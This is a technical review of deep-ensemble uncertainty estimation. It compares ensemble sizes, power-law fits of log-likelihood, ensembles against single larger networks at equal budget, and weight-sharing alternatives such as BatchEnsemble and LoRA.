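The calibration step matters because comparisons at the default temperature can rank methods in almost any order. In an ImageNet example from Ashukha and colleagues, each member received a different random crop of the photograph. The random crops worsened the ensemble's log-likelihood before temperature scaling but improved it afterward. To avoid using up training data, the researchers fitted the temperature on half of the test images, scored the other half, swapped the halves, and averaged the results over five random splits.

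Ashukha and colleagues tested four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and one architecture on ImageNet. Many popular techniques needed dozens of evaluations per input to match a deep ensemble of a few networks. Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference were among the weakest. Snapshot ensembles, which save several networks from one long training run, did much better on CIFAR, where the size of the deep ensemble they matched grew almost in proportion to the number of snapshots. On ImageNet this growth soon levelled off, which the researchers attribute to a poorly chosen learning-rate schedule. A single network run on several random crops of each ImageNet photograph did nearly as well as a plain deep ensemble with the same number of evaluations.

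Each added network helps less as M grows, so a large difference in the number of networks can mean a small difference in performance. Under the 1/M rule, going from one network to two removes half of the removable error, while going from 70 to 100 removes less than half a percent. In one case, about 70 snapshots on CIFAR-10 matched 100 independent networks. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the independent networks needed longer training, but the difference in log-likelihood between 70 snapshots and 70 independent networks may have been tiny.

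The deep ensemble equivalent is also based only on average scores on familiar inputs. Calibrated log-likelihood had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy across the models tested, so when such a score stops improving as members are added, this is mostly because accuracy has stopped improving. The score shows little about how much the members disagree on an unfamiliar input.

### A power law for NLL

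Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, found that a simple curve describes how NLL falls as members are added:

$$\mathrm{NLL}_M=c+b\,M^{a},\qquad a<0.$$

Here c is the NLL of an ensemble with unlimited networks, b is the total improvement in NLL from going from one network to unlimited networks, and a determines how quickly the NLL approaches c as networks are added.

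Theory predicts an exponent of −1 for large M. For one input, let μ be the average probability that networks from different random starts give to the true class, and σ² the variance of that probability. Expanding the logarithm around μ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{NLL}_M]=-\log\mu+\frac{1}{M}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2}+O\!\left(\frac{1}{M^2}\right).$$

The first term is the NLL of an unlimited ensemble. The linear term disappears because the deviation from μ is zero on average. The remaining gap is largest when σ is large relative to μ. With μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.3, the gap is about 0.025 for five members and 0.013 for ten. With μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, a hard input on which the networks differ widely, it is roughly 0.10 and 0.05. Most of the benefit of extra members therefore comes from difficult inputs.

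Lobacheva and colleagues tested the curve with two families of image classifier, VGG and WideResNet, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained many widths of each, with at least 64 VGG networks per width and more than 500 of the narrowest. For each ensemble size M, they divided the networks into separate ensembles and averaged the scores, keeping only sizes with at least three ensembles. The curve fitted closely over the whole range, from a single network up, although the exponent was slightly above −1. The evidence for WideResNet is weaker because the minimum at the standard width was twelve networks, enough for three ensembles of four.

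#### From five members to ten

One of the fits shows what the law implies for a decision between five members and ten. For the narrowest VGG on CIFAR-100, at a fixed temperature of 3, the parameters are a = −0.94, b = 0.067 and c = 2.4. The predicted improvement is

$$0.067\times\left(5^{-0.94}-10^{-0.94}\right)=0.067\times(0.220-0.115)\approx 0.007.$$

NLL falls from about 2.415 to 2.408. The absolute gain is small partly because a high temperature makes every network's probabilities more even, which leaves averaging little to improve. The share of the possible improvement achieved is more informative, since it doesn't depend on b. Five members achieve 78%, ten 89%, twenty 94% and fifty 97%. Five therefore give 88% of the improvement that ten do, the same figure as in the ImageNet results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. An exponent of −0.8 would lower that 88% only to 86%.

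Lobacheva and colleagues also used the law for forecasting. They trained six networks, measured calibrated NLL for one to four members, and extrapolated to larger ensembles. The errors were about 1% to 10% of the NLL, which they consider quite accurate. This may not be accurate enough for choosing between five members and ten, because an error of that size could easily hide the 2.5% reduction in NLL that the larger ensemble gave on ImageNet. The forecast is more useful for estimating whether ensembling will help a particular architecture at all. The widest WideResNets, for instance, gained less from ensembling than narrower ones, possibly because they needed stronger regularisation.

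#### When to apply the temperature

Whether temperature scaling is done before or after averaging can change how NLL varies with M. If every member's outputs are divided by the same temperature before averaging, NLL falls with M at every temperature. In some of the experiments, applying a high temperature to the averaged probabilities made NLL rise with M. This does not contradict Mattei and Garreau's guarantee, which covers a plain average of the members' predictions, not one that is rescaled afterwards. At the best temperature, the two procedures performed almost equally well. Even very large ensembles needed some scaling, and the best temperature settled to a constant as M grew.

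### The best training settings change with M

Most studies choose the training settings for a single network and use them at every ensemble size. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether this puts larger ensembles at a disadvantage. They trained ensembles of up to four classifiers on photographs and graphs, and up to eight on tables and news articles. At each size, they searched for the best weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting.

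In three of the four tasks, the best penalty became weaker as M grew. For the tabular data, it fell by about two thirds between one network and eight. For the news classifier, it was the same at every size. Larger ensembles probably do better with weaker penalties because the members then overfit in different ways, and averaging cancels part of the resulting error.

Retuning usually brought modest gains. It reduced the graph ensemble's error from 19.2% to 18.5% and its NLL from 0.443 to 0.435. On photographs, NLL fell from 0.129 to 0.127. The tabular ensemble became slightly more accurate, but its calibration error rose from 0.001 to 0.004. A study that uses settings tuned for a single network at every ensemble size may therefore understate how well larger ensembles perform, though probably not by much.

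The criterion for stopping training had a more consistent effect. Stopping when the ensemble's validation NLL no longer improved, instead of stopping each member separately, lowered both error and NLL in all four tasks. Members trained longer this way, and their own calibration generally got worse, but the ensemble's calibration improved in three tasks and stayed about the same in the fourth. Temperature scaling then brought no significant further benefit. Ashukha and colleagues had called it essential even for ensembles, so their advice may apply mainly to members tuned one at a time.

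### Street scenes with 2 to 20 members

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. In *A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification*, Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues (2024) trained networks to do this and also to estimate the distance to the surface at each pixel. Their main dataset, Cityscapes, has 2,975 training images and 500 validation images of city streets. They measured segmentation quality by mean intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region of a class divided by the number in either, averaged over all classes.

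This score rose from 74.35% with two members to just over 76.25% with twenty, while the typical depth error fell from 7.46 to just under 7.15. They labelled a pixel uncertain if its uncertainty exceeded the average for that image, then measured the share of certain pixels that were right and the share of wrong pixels that were uncertain. Neither measure improved significantly after 12 members, for segmentation or for depth. They recommend just over ten members as a reasonable compromise between performance and computation, and note that earlier work often recommends ten. They cite the original deep ensemble paper as one example, but its default is five.

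The curves for depth and segmentation have different shapes. Depth error fell from 7.54 with a single network to 7.16 with ten, and ten more members hardly changed it, as the 1/M rule predicts. The segmentation score rose from 73.8% with a single network to 75.5% with ten and just over 76.25% with twenty. The second ten members added nearly half as much as the nine before them, while the rule predicts about 6%. The segmentation score is intersection over union, which is not a convex loss, so the rule need not apply to it. The late rise could also come from the score giving rare classes the same weight as common ones, or from random differences between a few trained ensembles.

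The improvement before the levelling-off at 12 was small. Going from one network to ten raised the share of misclassified pixels marked as uncertain from 59.2% to 60.9%, and the corresponding share for depth from 47.2% to 49.3%. Even with ten members, the ensemble marked nearly two fifths of the misclassified pixels as certain. These networks may also have been more alike than the members of a standard deep ensemble, because their encoders, which extract features from the image, all started from the same pretrained weights. Only the layers after the encoders started from random weights.

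Error-detection scores are also hard to compare between ensembles of different sizes. Ashukha and colleagues point out that each model makes its own errors, so each is scored on a different detection problem. Suppose an ensemble of five misclassifies 100 pixels and marks 60 of them as uncertain. An ensemble of ten classifies ten of those 60 correctly and changes nothing else. It marks 50 of its 90 errors as uncertain, so its score is 56% rather than 60%, even though it makes fewer errors. Scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs don't have this problem, because the inputs to be detected are the same for every ensemble.

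*Uncertainty Quantification with Deep Ensembles for 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Wursthorn, Hillemann and Ulrich, 2024), from the same institute in Karlsruhe, shows that the choice of output matters too. The researchers trained ten networks to help locate objects and determine their orientation. They cite Ovadia and colleagues for good results with five members, but advise finding the right number for each application, and name eight as the optimal size for a dataset of industrial parts. Calibration scored 96% for the networks' intermediate outputs, where 100% is perfect, but only about 65% after a geometric algorithm had turned these outputs into object positions. The best size for the intermediate outputs may not be the best for the positions a robot would use.

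### Is the epistemic estimate stable?

The studies so far mostly scored predictions. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2023) examined how the entropy-based uncertainties themselves change with M. The experiments used artificial data with two input features and four classes, split into 6,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases. One set of ensembles contained between 2 and 50 very small networks, and a second set used decision trees. Average uncertainty was fairly stable over this range, and it differed much more between networks and trees than between ensemble sizes.

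They also compared five members with ten on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where 50 networks would have required too much computation. For each set of ten trained networks, they averaged the results over all 252 possible groups of five. They repeated this with smaller training sets and with blurrier, low-resolution images, and describe the results as quite robust.

The aleatoric part hardly changed, but the epistemic part was lower with five members than with ten in every comparison. On CIFAR-10 with the full training set, for example, it was 0.059 with five and 0.071 with ten. For deep ensembles, it was 11% to 17% lower across datasets and conditions. It was lower because small ensembles are biased downward, and the corresponding figure for variance would be 11%. As with variance, the difference matters mainly to someone who tunes a threshold with ten members and then deploys five, because alarms would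 become rarer.

Wimmer and colleagues also report standard deviations across the groups of five, but these are a poor guide to how much newly trained ensembles would differ. Groups drawn from the same ten networks share members, which roughly halves the variance of a simple average compared with separately trained groups. The tables also seem to contain an error that inflates the standard deviations. Averaging the aleatoric uncertainty over all 252 groups should give exactly the ten-member value, but the reported averages are consistently about 0.4% too low. One group entered as zero would explain this and would add a spurious spread of about 6% of the mean.

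### Where the gains became small

The table groups these results by what the researchers measured. It includes the ImageNet figures from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues and the detection experiments from Christensen and colleagues.

| Measure | Study and task | Sizes compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2016), ImageNet | 1–10 | Five gave 89% of the error reduction of ten |
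| Accuracy | Landgraf and colleagues (2024), street segmentation | 2–20 | Highest at 20 |
| Depth error | Landgraf and colleagues (2024), street scenes | 2–20 | Almost no gain after 10 |
| NLL | Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2016), ImageNet | 1–10 | Five gave 88% of the improvement of ten |
| NLL | Lobacheva and colleagues (2020), narrowest VGG on CIFAR-100 | 1 to over 100 | 78% of the possible gain at 5, 89% at 10 |
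| Quality under distortion | Ovadia and colleagues (2019), CIFAR-10 | Up to 50 | Most of the gain by 5 |
| Calibration | Wursthorn and colleagues (2024), industrial parts | Up to 10 | Eight named as optimal |
| Ranking of errors | Landgraf and colleagues (2024), street scenes | 2–20 | No significant gain after 12 |
| Average epistemic uncertainty | Wimmer and colleagues (2023), MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 5 and 10 | 11–17% lower with five |
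| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Christensen and colleagues (2026), CIFAR-10 and MNIST | Several | Improved as members were added |

The evidence is strongest for accuracy and NLL, and weakest for detection and the ranking of errors, which a monitor relies on. The studies that support five members date from 2016 to 2020 and used image classifiers that are small by current standards. Fredsgaard and Schmidt's experiments are recent, but they stop at eight members.

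### How five and ten can both be right

The recommended ensemble size depends on the criterion used to read the curve. On a curve that follows the 1/M rule, five members achieve 80% of the possible improvement, 12 achieve 92% and 20 achieve 95%. Five members are enough to get most of the gain, but the curve looks flat only from about 12, after which each additional member adds less than 0.7 percentage points. Ovadia and colleagues reported where most of the gain had been made, and Landgraf and colleagues reported where the curve looked flat, so their conclusions conflict less than they appear to.

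Whether the remaining gain is worthwhile depends on its absolute size. Going from five members to ten provides about 10% of the total possible improvement, which is 0.4 percentage points if ensembling could reduce a classifier's error rate by four points in all, but only 0.05 if it could reduce it by half a point. For squared error, the percentage gained at each step is the same however similar the members are, so there is little reason to expect a task that benefits less from ensembling to need more members before its average error levels off.

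How the ensemble is used matters more. Five members may be enough to improve the average prediction, but the variance estimated from them has a typical error of 71% on a single input, compared with 47% for ten. An engineer who sets an alarm on that variance has good reason to prefer ten even if accuracy no longer improves. The studies here provide little direct evidence on this, since none measured how often separately trained ensembles of the same size would give different alarms on the same input.

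### What these experiments leave out

Testing ten separate ensembles of 20 members requires training 200 networks, so most researchers train far fewer and reuse them. If the same networks appear in the ensembles of 10, 11 and 12, the curve between those sizes will look smooth even if a new set of networks would have produced different scores. Lobacheva and colleagues didn't reuse networks among ensembles of the same size, but they averaged the scores. The average shows how well a typical ensemble of five performs, but an engineer deploys only one ensemble, which may be worse than average.

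Averages over a test set can also hide what happens on rare inputs. Suppose 20 of 10,000 test images show something unusual, such as an overturned lorry. If going from five members to ten reduces the NLL on those images from 3 to 2 and changes nothing else, the average falls by 0.002. This is no larger than the standard errors that Fredsgaard and Schmidt report for NLL on their graph and news tasks, so the curve would look flat, even though the monitor may have been installed for those 20 images. Such cases are plausible because, according to the power-law derivation, extra members help most where the networks differ widely and give the true class a low probability.

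None of these studies required the ensemble to finish by a deadline. The score for 12 members applies only if all 12 outputs are available before anyone uses the result. If a controller has time for only four evaluations per cycle, the useful comparison is between four members and other methods that fit in the same time.

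## Several small networks or one large one at the same budget

The experiments so far compare ensembles of different sizes. But the budget for five networks could instead go to one network about five times as large, which may predict better. Studies of this choice have reached different conclusions, partly because they held different quantities equal.

### What counts as the same budget

An ensemble can be compared with a single network that matches its total number of weights, its training computation or its running time. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compares ensembles with two kinds of single network. All the networks predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Training one takes computation roughly proportional to its number of weights times its number of training tokens. The table shows both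 comparisons for an ensemble of four, with invented sizes and relative units of computation.

| Option | Total weights | Training tokens per network | Training computation | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four networks of 1 billion weights | 4 billion | 20 billion | 80 | 4 |
| One network with the same total weights | 4 billion | 20 billion | 80 | 4 |
| One network with fewer weights and more text | 2 billion | 40 billion | 80 | 2 |

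All three options take the same training computation. The network of 2 billion weights is usually the harder one for the ensemble to beat, because a language model makes the best use of its training computation when its size and its training text grow together. It also needs only half as much arithmetic per prediction as the ensemble. In general, an ensemble of M networks needs √M times as much arithmetic per prediction as a single network scaled this way, which matters when predictions have a time limit.

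The budget can also be running time. Four small networks can run at once on separate processors, whereas the layers of a deep network have to run in order. The ensemble may lose this advantage on one shared chip. Lobacheva and colleagues found that a few small networks were moderately slower, in both training and use, than one wide network with the same total number of weights.

The answer can also depend on how performance is measured. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied ensembles of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Averaging the members' outputs generally improved the training loss but did not consistently improve image quality.

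### Splitting one network into several

Lobacheva and colleagues, whose power law describes how NLL falls with M, also tested dividing a fixed number of weights among several networks, which they call a memory split. The number of weights in a convolutional network grows roughly with the square of its width, the number of filters in each layer. Four VGG networks of half the standard width therefore have about as many weights as one standard VGG, which has 15.3 million.

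They used the classifiers from their power-law experiments and tuned weight decay and dropout separately for each size. Otherwise, a large network might do worse only because its settings suited a smaller one. They compared the networks after temperature scaling because the uncalibrated NLL of a single VGG did not fall steadily as the network grew.

Several medium-sized networks often beat one large network with the same total number of weights, on both calibrated NLL and accuracy. The best number of networks was usually much higher than one, and splitting helped even when the budget was smaller than one standard-size network. The best split could be predicted from six trained networks of each size. The prediction was usually exactly right or one step away on the grid of sizes tested, and being one step away made a negligible difference to NLL.

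A second power law helps explain why splitting works. For a single VGG on CIFAR-100, the part of the calibrated NLL that depends on size is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights. Dividing the weights among four networks therefore doubles that part for each member. In a large network this part is already small, so doubling it raises each member's NLL only slightly, and averaging the four predictions can lower the NLL by more than that.

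Beyond a certain size, however, making the members larger worsened the ensemble's NLL. Lobacheva and colleagues suspect that the largest networks needed stronger regularisation despite the tuning. If so, the experiment was somewhat unfair to the single large network. It also used only small photographs, and it compared the quality of predictions rather than the usefulness of the members' disagreement.

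### A single network that matches the ensemble

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* whether an ensemble offers anything that a single network of equal accuracy lacks. They compared the two at equal performance rather than equal budget, so their results could hold even if splitting a fixed number of weights among several networks improves accuracy.

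They began with the belief that ensembles recognise unfamiliar inputs because their members disagree on them. If a network's uncertainty is U = 1 − Σp², where the sum runs over its class probabilities, then

$$U(\text{ensemble})=\text{variance among members}+\text{average }U\text{ of the members}.$$

The variance was higher on images from a different source than the training data, but the members were also individually less certain on those images. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images with the same average U, the variance was almost the same. The remaining differences were only a few percentage points or were not statistically significant. This held for ten architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, with five members per ensemble. The members' own uncertainty, rather than their disagreement, therefore explained why the ensembles were more uncertain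 on shifted images.

They then compared four ResNet-18 networks with a single larger network, a WideResNet-18-4. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Both the ensemble and the larger network scored about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of the test set. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for much the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and about 0.77 on the new one.

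For the Brier score, the variance among the members equals the amount by which averaging their predictions improves on a typical member. Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement on an image estimates how much a larger network would improve the prediction. This disagreement still indicates epistemic uncertainty, since a better model could reduce the error, but in their view a single larger network can offer the same benefit.

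Robustness showed the same pattern. Across many single networks, accuracy on ordinary images predicts accuracy on shifted images quite closely. Ensembles followed the same trend, and the coefficients of their fitted line differed from those for single networks by at most 1%. Ensembles were also no more robust than expected on NLL, Brier score or calibration, even when their members had different architectures.

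A larger network can replace an ensemble only if the extra size makes it better. Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the number of filters did not help on strongly distorted images. Abe and colleagues call ensembling a reliable way to improve performance and acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy. Their shifted images showed the same classes as the training data, so the experiment did not test objects of a class the network had never seen, which a monitor may have to recognise.

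### How much of the error disagreement reveals

Whether a larger network or more members will help depends partly on how much of the error the members have in common. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this in language models. Suppose E is the irreducible loss, the average NLL that would remain even if a model knew the true probability of every next token. Some uncertainty always remains because a sentence can continue in several ways. The rest of a model's loss is reducible. With L̄ for the members' average loss and L_ens for the ensemble's loss,

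$$\underbrace{\bar L-E}_{\text{reducible loss of a member}}=\underbrace{\bar L-L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{revealed by disagreement}}+\underbrace{L_{\text{ens}}-E}_{\text{shared}}.$$

The revealed part is the loss that averaging removes. The shared part is what the members still get wrong together because of limits in their architecture, training data or training procedure. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the revealed part visible and the shared part invisible.

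They mainly combine the members by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to one. The revealed part then equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the combined prediction to each member's prediction. A monitor could calculate this average before the outcome is known, because it depends only on the predictions. They also multiply this average by M/(M−1), the same correction as for variance, to estimate its value for an unlimited ensemble.

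Treating all reducible loss as epistemic uncertainty is justified only if the models are well calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 public models, which improved their loss by less than 0.34%. Such small gains suggest that miscalibration was not a major problem, though they don't prove that the models were perfectly calibrated.

#### Disagreement falls more slowly than shared error

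The study used several families of public models and a set of small models trained for the purpose. The Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families include models that differ only in their random seeds. Other comparisons paired models of similar size from different releases, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The researchers tested the public models on web text collected in August 2026 to limit overlap with the training data.

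For a model with N weights, the revealed loss ρ followed a power law:

$$\rho(N)=c\,N^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma\approx 0.08\text{ to }0.20.$$

The constant c depends on the family. Making the members ten times larger reduces their disagreement by 17% to 37%. The shared part fell faster, by 32% to 53% for the same increase (exponents of 0.17 to 0.33). Disagreement fell quickly on easy tokens and slowly on difficult ones, which may explain why the overall decline is so gradual.

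Larger models had less error, and disagreement among ensemble members revealed a larger share of it. Between Delphi models of 1.0 billion and 9.7 billion weights, the revealed loss fell by 35%. With the highest value of E that the researchers allow, the total reducible loss fell by 55%, so the revealed share rose from 10% to 14%. Across all the sets of models that differed only in their seeds, the share at this value of E was between 5% and 15%, so most of the error was common to all members of a set.

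But nobody knows the irreducible loss of web text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it at 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The upper limit is the lowest loss among the models they tested. This table applies different values of the irreducible loss to their measurements of the two Delphi sizes.

| Assumed irreducible loss (nats per byte) | Revealed share, 1.0 billion weights | Revealed share, 9.7 billion weights |
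|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 9.4% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 10.1% | 14.4% |

Within the plausible range of E, the share rises with size, but the increase could be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.3 percentage points. If E is below about 0.20, the trend reverses for the Delphi family. The finding that disagreement itself falls slowly is firmer, because measuring disagreement does not involve E.

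Longer extrapolations are even less certain. At a trillion weights, the fitted curves give a revealed share between 13% and 33%, depending on the family. The data also do not show whether the total reducible loss or only its shared part follows a power law. The fitted laws for the total and the revealed part cannot both hold indefinitely, because disagreement would eventually reveal more than 100% of the error.

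#### The size beyond which more members should win

An ensemble beats a single larger network if averaging removes more loss than the extra size would. Suppose the part of a network's loss that depends on its size is aN^(−α), where a and α are constants. With the same training text, a network M times as large lowers the loss by aN^(−α)(1 − M^(−α)). Averaging M members of size N lowers it by (1 − 1/M)cN^(−γ). If α is larger than γ, the benefit of extra size shrinks faster as N grows, and the ensemble wins once N exceeds

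$$N^*=\left[\frac{a\,(1-M^{-\alpha})}{c\,(1-1/M)}\right]^{1/(\alpha-\gamma)}.$$

If the single network can have fewer weights and train on more text, as in the table of budgets, the crossover comes at a larger size.

Most of the ensembles tested had a higher loss than the larger single model, although the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. The Pythia models, which all trained on the same amount of text, show why. According to the fitted law, doubling a Pythia model's size removes about 12% of its reducible loss. The measured disagreement implies that averaging two separately trained models removes only about 5.5% when each has 405 million weights, and about 7% when each has 6.9 billion.

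The predicted crossover is also very sensitive to errors in the fit. The exponents α and γ differ by only about 0.1, so the ratio in brackets is raised to roughly the tenth power. A 10% error in that ratio would change the predicted size by a factor of 2.6. This formula alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing between an ensemble and a larger network.

Ensembles did better on unfamiliar kinds of text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested the models on chess games, music notation, chemical formulas and mathematical proofs. Disagreement between an ensemble's networks was sometimes several times higher on these than on ordinary web text, and some ensembles outperformed the larger single model. A comparison on ordinary inputs may therefore understate how useful an ensemble is in a system that often receives unusual ones.

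### When training data are scarce

A larger network gains less when new data is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models many times over on the same 200 million tokens. With standard settings, adding repetitions or weights eventually made the loss worse. Strong regularisation solved this, but it required up to about 30 times the usual weight decay.

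The loss of a well-regularised single model then approached a limit of 3.43 as the model grew. For ensembles of models with 300 million weights each, the loss approached 3.34 as the number of models grew. Three such models had a lower loss than the limit predicted for a single model. At a total of 600 million weights, the fitted law gives a loss of 3.51 for one model, and the 1/M rule gives about 3.47 for two models of 300 million each.

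Letting the members overfit more helped large ensembles further. More repetitions and less weight decay lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27, even though these settings were worse for a single model. This agrees with Fredsgaard and Schmidt's results on weight decay. All these limits are extrapolations, but when the researchers repeated the training with three seeds, the single model's limit varied by at most 0.02, much less than the gap between it and the ensemble's limit.

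Scarce data probably explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Lobacheva and colleagues trained on the same small photographs 200 times, which resembles the setting of Kim and colleagues. The Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so the larger ones could still benefit considerably from their extra capacity. A robotics team with few recorded runs may be closer to the scarce-data setting, where several smaller networks have a better chance of outperforming one large one.

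Kim and colleagues also distilled an ensemble of eight into a single model of 300 million weights by training it to reproduce the ensemble's predictions. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary model of the same size. The distilled model is useful if only the average prediction matters, since it needs one evaluation instead of eight. But it outputs only one prediction, so there is no disagreement to measure.

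### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch offers one explanation of why larger networks disagree less. He divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, averaged the predictions within each group, and measured how much the group averages differed on pictures of house numbers. The larger the groups, the less their averages differed, as the 1/M rule predicts.

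Detection of the house numbers also slowly worsened as the groups grew. Part of this decline may have occurred because dividing the same 24 networks into larger groups left fewer groups to compare, and a spread calculated from fewer predictions is noisier.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network behaves internally like an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then resemble an ensemble of ensembles, with little disagreement between its members. He found a similar pattern in simple networks trained on handwritten digits, whose mutual information fell as they became wider, although their accuracy hardly changed. He acknowledges that there could be other explanations.

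He also links the effect to theory by stating that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function, whatever their starting weights, but this is not true in general. In Gerken and Kessel's infinite-width analysis, outputs still vary between random starts. Wider networks may therefore still disagree, though perhaps less than narrower ones.

Lower disagreement does not always make detection worse. In the digit experiment, the average gap in uncertainty between digits and pictures of clothing shrank as the networks became wider, but the AUROC for telling them apart improved slightly. The scores still ranked the images well but were all closer to zero, so a fixed alarm threshold tuned on small networks could miss cases after an upgrade to larger ones. An engineer would have to tune it again on the new ensemble.

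### What a monitor would lose with one large network

If a controller needs only an accurate prediction, one large network is often the better choice when data are plentiful. A monitor also needs a warning when that prediction may be wrong. A large classifier can supply its own confidence, and the results of Abe and colleagues suggest that this may be enough for shifted images of familiar classes. But a network that outputs only a distance gives no indication of uncertainty, and if it also outputs a variance, that variance describes the noise it learned from the training data. In the earlier obstacle example, only the disagreement between ensemble members distinguished the two inputs.

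Experiments with language models provide some evidence that disagreement can add information. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how well disagreement predicted a model's error at individual points in a text. Since the true probabilities are unknown, they measured the error against a stronger model. The table shows how much of the variation in error each score explained, for the largest members tested in each public family.

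| Family | Disagreement between members | Entropy of one member |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 35% | 27% |
| DataDecide | 27% | 13% |
| Qwen | 54% | 10% |
| Delphi | 35% | 12% |

Entropy predicted the error better in the small models that the researchers trained themselves, so the advantage does not hold for every model. The researchers also counted an error only where the stronger model gave a different prediction, so they missed mistakes that the two models shared.

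These results may differ from those of Abe and colleagues because the tasks differ. Text often has many reasonable continuations, so a language model's entropy can be high even when the model has nothing more to learn. Most photographs in a benchmark have one clear label, so uncertainty about them is more likely to indicate a mistake. If this explanation is right, disagreement should be most useful for tasks with high aleatoric uncertainty, such as predicting where a pedestrian will walk next.

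Agreement among members is weak evidence that a prediction is right, because members trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and adding more of them would probably not reveal it. Training members to disagree doesn't solve this either. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalized agreement during training, which increased disagreement but made each member worse, and the ensemble barely improved.

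A designer could also use a large network for control and a small ensemble as the monitor. The ensemble's disagreement would then measure the smaller networks' uncertainty. Abe and colleagues found that small networks disagree most on images where a larger network improves on them, so this monitor might raise alarms on inputs that the large network handles well. It could also miss the large network's mistakes unless it compares the ensemble's predictions with the large network's.

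## Networks that share weights to imitate an ensemble

A monitor that relies on disagreement needs several predictions for each input, but these don't have to come from networks trained separately from start to finish. In a weight-sharing ensemble, the predictors have most of their weights in common, so they need fewer resources than a deep ensemble. Other substitutes save several networks from one training run, or replace the finished ensemble with a single network. Each method reduces at least one of training, storage, arithmetic and running time. Many also reduce the disagreement between predictions, which is easy to overlook because accuracy may hardly change.

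### Several predictions from one training run

Dropout switches off random units during training to limit overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on afterwards, so repeated evaluations of one input give different predictions. Only one network has to be trained and stored, but evaluating it several times takes as much computation as evaluating that many separate networks of the same size.

*BatchEnsemble* (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020) found no significant difference between 8 evaluations and 128 on distorted CIFAR-10 images. Epistemic uncertainty should rise when training data are scarce, but the paper also found that the dropout predictions disagreed about as much after training on all of CIFAR-10 as after training on a fifth of it.

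A snapshot ensemble consists of copies of one network saved at different points in training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, falls until the network settles and a copy is saved, then jumps back up so that the network settles somewhere else. This reduces only the training computation, because the user still has to store and run M networks. Thuy and Benoit found that a few early snapshots differed a lot from the rest, while most of the later ones agreed closely. Early snapshots tend to be inaccurate, so some of this disagreement reflects poor training rather than an unfamiliar input.

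Sakai, Tsuge and Hasegawa (2025), in *Noisy Deep Ensemble*, trained one network fully, copied it, added random noise to each copy's weights and briefly retrained the copies. They write that retraining without the noise leaves the copies too similar. Training ten members took 700 passes through the data, compared with 2,000 for a standard ensemble. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was slightly higher than a standard ensemble's with the VGG16 architecture (66.2% against 65.3%) but clearly lower with EfficientNetB0 (72.8% against 77.8%).

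### Small changes to a shared weight matrix

BatchEnsemble, the method that Wen and colleagues introduced, gives every member the same weight matrix W and rescales it differently for each one. Member i has two short lists of numbers, rᵢ with one number per input and sᵢ with one per output:

$$W_i=W\circ r_i s_i^{\top}.$$

The circle means entry-by-entry multiplication. The weight between input a and output b is therefore the shared weight times the a-th number in rᵢ times the b-th number in sᵢ. Training adjusts the shared matrix and both lists.

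For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks store 4,000,000 weights. BatchEnsemble stores 1,000,000 shared weights and 2,000 numbers for each of the four members, or 1,008,000 in all.

Sharing W reduces storage but not arithmetic. The program can avoid building each matrix Wᵢ by multiplying the inputs by rᵢ, applying W and multiplying the results by sᵢ, but it still has to apply W once for each member. For one input, four members need 4,008,000 multiplications in this layer, slightly more than four separate networks would.

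BatchEnsemble can still be faster than four separate networks, because it processes four copies of the input as a single batch. A graphics processor with idle capacity may take little longer to process four copies than one. Wen and colleagues report that four members ran three times as fast as four separate networks. The speedup would be small on a processor that one network already keeps busy.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds to the shared matrix instead of rescaling it. It freezes the weights W₀ of a pretrained network and learns a small correction, called an adapter, for each member:

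$$W_i=W_0+B_iA_i.$$

Bᵢ is a tall, narrow matrix and Aᵢ a short, wide one. Their common inner dimension is the rank, which limits how complicated the correction can be. With rank 8, an adapter for the 1,000 by 1,000 layer has 16,000 weights, so four members need 1,064,000 in all, including the 1,000,000 they share.

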